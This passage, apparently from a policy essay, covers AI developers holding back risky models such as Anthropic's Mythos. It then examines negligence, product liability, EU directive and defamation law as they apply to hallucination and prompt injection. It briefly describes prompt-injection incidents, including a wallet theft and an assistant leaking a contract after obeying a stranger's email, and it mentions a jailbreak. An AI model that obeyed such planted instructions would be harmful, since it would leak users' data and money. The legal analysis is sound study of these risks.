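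Finally, if one company holds back, its customers may go to another. Withholding a product then reduces harm only if

share of users who switch × (harm per user of the rival ÷ harm per user of the withheld product) < 1.

Suppose a company withholds a product and 60% of its users switch to a rival's. If the rival's product is equally risky, withholding the first one cuts the harm by 40%. If it is twice as risky, the harm rises by 20%. Comet was already available when OpenAI released its Atlas browser, so keeping Atlas off the market might have protected few people. The objection is weaker against small restrictions, because few customers would change browsers to avoid a confirmation request.

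Switching affects how much harm one company's restraint would prevent, but a company that skipped a cheap safeguard is not blameless just because a competitor would have skipped it too.

### What holding back has cost Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, citing its large increase in capabilities. The main concern was hacking. In an announcement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the company said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before relying on them for one like Mythos.

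Meanwhile, selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use Mythos to find software weaknesses so that these could be fixed. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they pay for its own service, and may win it customers.

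The delay probably hurt Anthropic more. Amodei said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Access was therefore restricted for about four of the eight months between Anthropic's first Mythos-class models and that announcement. This partly supports the objection that others will fill the gap, but the delay also gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before the general release.

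Anthropic waited until its safeguards were better before it released Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. An early jailbreak showed that the safeguards were still incomplete. A developer can choose to wait for better safeguards even if nobody knows how to build perfect ones.

Anthropic made a similar choice in the autumn, when it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause delayed some launches. Amodei called such delays costly but gave no figure in that passage.

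In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This is compatible with his earlier hope that research will end jailbreaks, because a developer can withhold a model while its researchers look for better safeguards.

Some press coverage confused the release pause with Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay. The delay may have little effect on progress because other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the calculation slightly underestimated the delay.

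According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the delays to ruin the company, but the rise may have had little to do with safety, because rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend.

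People disagree about how much credit Anthropic deserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Whatever its motives, Anthropic withheld Mythos for months and remained one of the leading developers. A company with a smaller lead or less money might find it much harder to do the same.

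Anthropic's restraint has also been selective. It held back models that might help criminals attack many organisations at once, but it offers a browser assistant with an "Act without asking" mode. These priorities may be sensible, since a stolen mailbox does less damage than a campaign of attacks on hospitals or banks. But we can learn little from the Mythos decision about how companies treat more ordinary risks.

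For those risks, a company usually gives up much less by choosing the less exposed option than by delaying a model. A browser maker, for example, can turn on logged-out mode by default and still release its product on time.

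## How the law treats a known defect that has no fix

Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care, which can include limiting the damage from a fault that nobody can repair. A court can therefore decide whether a browser maker should have turned on logged-out mode by default, even though prompt injection has no known fix. Some legal rules are stricter and make a company liable however careful it was, while others are more lenient and require proof that it knew about the particular error.

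### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew accidentally set the *Anna C* adrift in New York harbour while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. It sank with a cargo of flour that belonged to the US government. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided that the barge's owner should have kept someone on board during working hours in daylight. On his test, a company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

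B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot gets 1% of refund questions wrong, and each wrong answer costs a customer $600. For $2 per answer, an employee could check the chatbot's replies before customers see them and would catch 80% of the errors. The check saves

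80% × 1% × $600 = $4.80

per answer, which is more than $2, so the agency should pay for it. If a wrong answer about baggage sizes costs a customer only $50, checking saves $0.40 per answer, and the agency can reasonably skip it.

A company isn't negligent for leaving out a precaution that doesn't exist, so it doesn't have to know how to stop a model from hallucinating. Its knowledge of the failure still matters, because courts find companies negligent only for risks they could have foreseen. Once researchers have published a failure, a company can hardly argue that it thought the probability of harm was zero.

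The probability of harm (P) is much harder to estimate for prompt injection, but sometimes a rough guess is enough. The theft from Grok's wallet took at least $150,000, so even a 1% chance of such a theft would have justified spending up to $1,500 to prevent it. A spending limit would probably have cost much less.

American juries usually hear about "reasonable care" rather than a formula. The formula's main use is to make a company count other people's losses as if they were its own.

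### Safer designs and unavoidably unsafe products

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, which many courts follow. Under its 1998 Restatement on product liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states instead judge a design by how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be.

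The alternative design only has to be safer, so one can exist even when the failure has no fix. An AI browser could run in logged-out mode by default, and some office assistants could use a restricted design like CaMeL, which completes somewhat fewer tasks than an undefended agent. A court would have to decide whether that loss of usefulness was reasonable, and the answer might differ between an assistant that sends meeting minutes to colleagues and one that handles a whole inbox.

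An older rule covers products that nobody can make safe. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) makes sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they took all possible care. Its comment k makes an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products, which in the present state of knowledge are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". The main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm but prevented a dreadful death. Sellers were not strictly liable for it if they prepared it properly and gave proper warnings.

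A language model fits part of this description. Nobody knows how to guarantee that one will never state a falsehood or follow a planted instruction, and its developer can warn users. But a company can change almost everything around a model, including which files it can read and how much money it can move, while the makers of the rabies vaccine could not remove its dangers without losing its benefits. Comment k therefore suits a model on its own better than an agent with access to a bank account.

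The product's benefits must also justify its risks. A model that helped doctors recognise a deadly disease might meet this condition, but a shopping agent that reads its user's mail would be less likely to. A patient who accepts a vaccine bears the risk and gets much of the benefit. But if a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to write an email that tricks a bank's customers, those customers get no benefit from the chatbot and never see its warnings. American courts have mostly applied comment k to prescription drugs and vaccines, so extending it to chatbots would be a large step.

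It is also unsettled whether a chatbot is legally a product. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that if it is, a well-developed body of law applies, which some people call "highly punitive". In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned its app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. Under that distinction, a false statement seems to be an expressed idea, while giving an agent unrestricted access to files seems to be a design choice.

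Wrong medical advice is harder to classify. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who says ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The alleged fault is in what the chatbot wrote, but the injury is physical, which product liability law usually covers.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. According to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*, an introductory note says the law should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as its manufacturer, so a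 shop that offers a chatbot under its own brand could be liable along with the model's developer.

Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. It isn't defective merely because a better product exists.

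A manufacturer can use the development-risk defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product reached the market or while the manufacturer still controlled it. A discoverable defect falls outside the defence even if nobody could repair it. Researchers described hallucination in 2018 and prompt injection in 2022, so a developer that launches an assistant in 2027 could hardly claim that either was undiscoverable.

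An English court dealt with a similar problem in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under the law that implemented the 1985 directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge rejected the development-risk defence because the risk was already known. A developer that knows 1% of its model's answers will be wrong, but not which ones, is in much the same position. When deciding whether the blood was defective, the judge also refused to consider whether the infections were avoidable. Later English judges have disagreed with him on that point.

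The defence might still work when the attack is of a new kind. Microsoft knew about prompt injection before EchoLeak, but it could have argued that nobody had yet discovered the particular gap in its list of approved addresses. The directive doesn't specify whether "defectiveness" means the general weakness or the individual gap. The argument would probably fail, because the defence requires that the defect could not be discovered, not just that the manufacturer hadn't discovered it, and Aim's researchers found this gap from outside the company.

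EU countries can restrict the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, Spain did so for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. The new directive lets countries keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new rules for specific categories of product if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. For hallucination and prompt injection, the defence would probably fail even in countries that don't restrict it.

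A bigger obstacle for claimants is that the directive covers only some types of damage. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A passenger like Moffatt, who paid too much for a flight, would therefore have no claim under it. Neither would a company whose assistant mailed a contract to a stranger, because the company isn't an individual and copying a file doesn't destroy it.

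### What a disclaimer achieves

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A warning could still affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, since courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product. In the United States, warnings helped one developer win a defamation case.

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The suit contained no such accusation. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) explains that Riehl knew ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings, and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The judge, Tracie Cason, ruled that a reasonable reader in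 Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this rule would amount to strict liability, because a developer could not operate a language model without being liable for its mistakes, "no matter the care it took". Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he did not contest the OpenAI expert's description of the company's efforts to avoid errors as industry-leading.

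This ruling rejects the simplest version of the argument against deployment, that releasing a product with a known flaw is itself negligent. A claimant who could name a cheap precaution OpenAI had left out would have a better case. Goldman warns against reading much into a decision about such a weak lawsuit. He also points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it.

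A general warning may not protect a company that has received a specific complaint. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI products made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and criminal convictions. As a public figure, he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

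In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Starbuck says he began using public posts in December 2023 to tell Google about false statements, and sent two letters to its legal department in summer 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams accepted that ignoring such complaints could support a finding of actual malice. She postponed the question of disclaimers because the court did not yet know what warnings users had seen.

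The ruling doesn't establish that Starbuck is right, because at this stage he only had to show that his claim was possible. Adams even had to accept Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure he says came from the AI itself. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a system he accused of constantly making things up, which seems a fair point for a later stage of the case.

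Other American suits have also left the main questions open. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reports that Starbuck settled an earlier case against Meta in August 2025 and became its adviser on political bias and hallucination. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google because an AI Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal court decided only that the case belonged in state court.

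### An order to stop repeating a falsehood

German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement even if the company was not careless. LG München I (2026) made such an order on 28 May 2026 in the Munich publishers' case against Google. The court treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement and found that Google could have compared the overview with the web pages it drew on.

Google had also received a warning. The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February, and Google told them to use an online form, which they did. The publishers said a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The original text no longer appeared by the time of the judgment, but the court still issued the order because nobody could be sure the software would not produce it again.

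Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. The court ordered Google to prevent an error that nobody knows how to eliminate, but German courts impose these fines only if the company is at fault for the violation. Google could also switch off AI Overviews for searches that include the publishers' names, which doesn't require a better model. Google planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

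Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about AI Overviews that suggested cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that those summaries largely stuck to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The Munich summary had connected the publishers to certain companies, though none of its sources did. If other courts follow this distinction, a developer could reduce its legal risk by keeping its summaries close to their sources.

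### Open questions about prompt injection

None of these rulings concerns stolen data, so they provide little guidance on prompt injection. Suppose a company's AI assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email and sends out a confidential contract. The table shows what the company would have to prove against the assistant's maker under each rule.

| Legal rule | What the claimant must prove about the maker | Would it cover the stolen contract? |
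|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US) | It did not take reasonable care | Perhaps, but many courts reject claims for purely financial loss |
| Defective design (US) | In many states, that it left out a reasonable alternative design | Probably not, without an injury or damage to other property |
| EU product liability | That its product was defective, with no need to prove knowledge or carelessness | No |
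| Defamation of a public figure (US) | It knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth | No, because a leak is not a false statement |

The company would probably have to rely on its contract with the maker, which may limit compensation. If the stolen file contained personal data, European data protection law would also apply. It requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. This test is similar to Hand's comparison. A court could therefore accept that no model resists every planted instruction and still ask why the assistant was able to send files to strangers.

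Under the EU directive, a third party's act, such as an attack, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for the injuries the directive covers. American negligence law is less clear-cut, but a crime generally doesn't excuse a company whose duty was to guard against that kind of crime. After years of published attacks, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that a malicious email was unforeseeable.

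It is less clear how courts would divide responsibility between the model's developer and the deployer. Under the EU directive, the maker of a component is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. A developer could argue that its model became dangerous only when the deployer connected it to both an inbox and a file store. The deployer could reply that the developer had advertised the model for that purpose.

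The directive also allows courts to reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, for example by ignoring a warning. A user who turned on "Act without asking" mode might therefore receive less. A reduction would be harder to justify for someone who only asked the assistant to summarise their email, since that is what the product is for.
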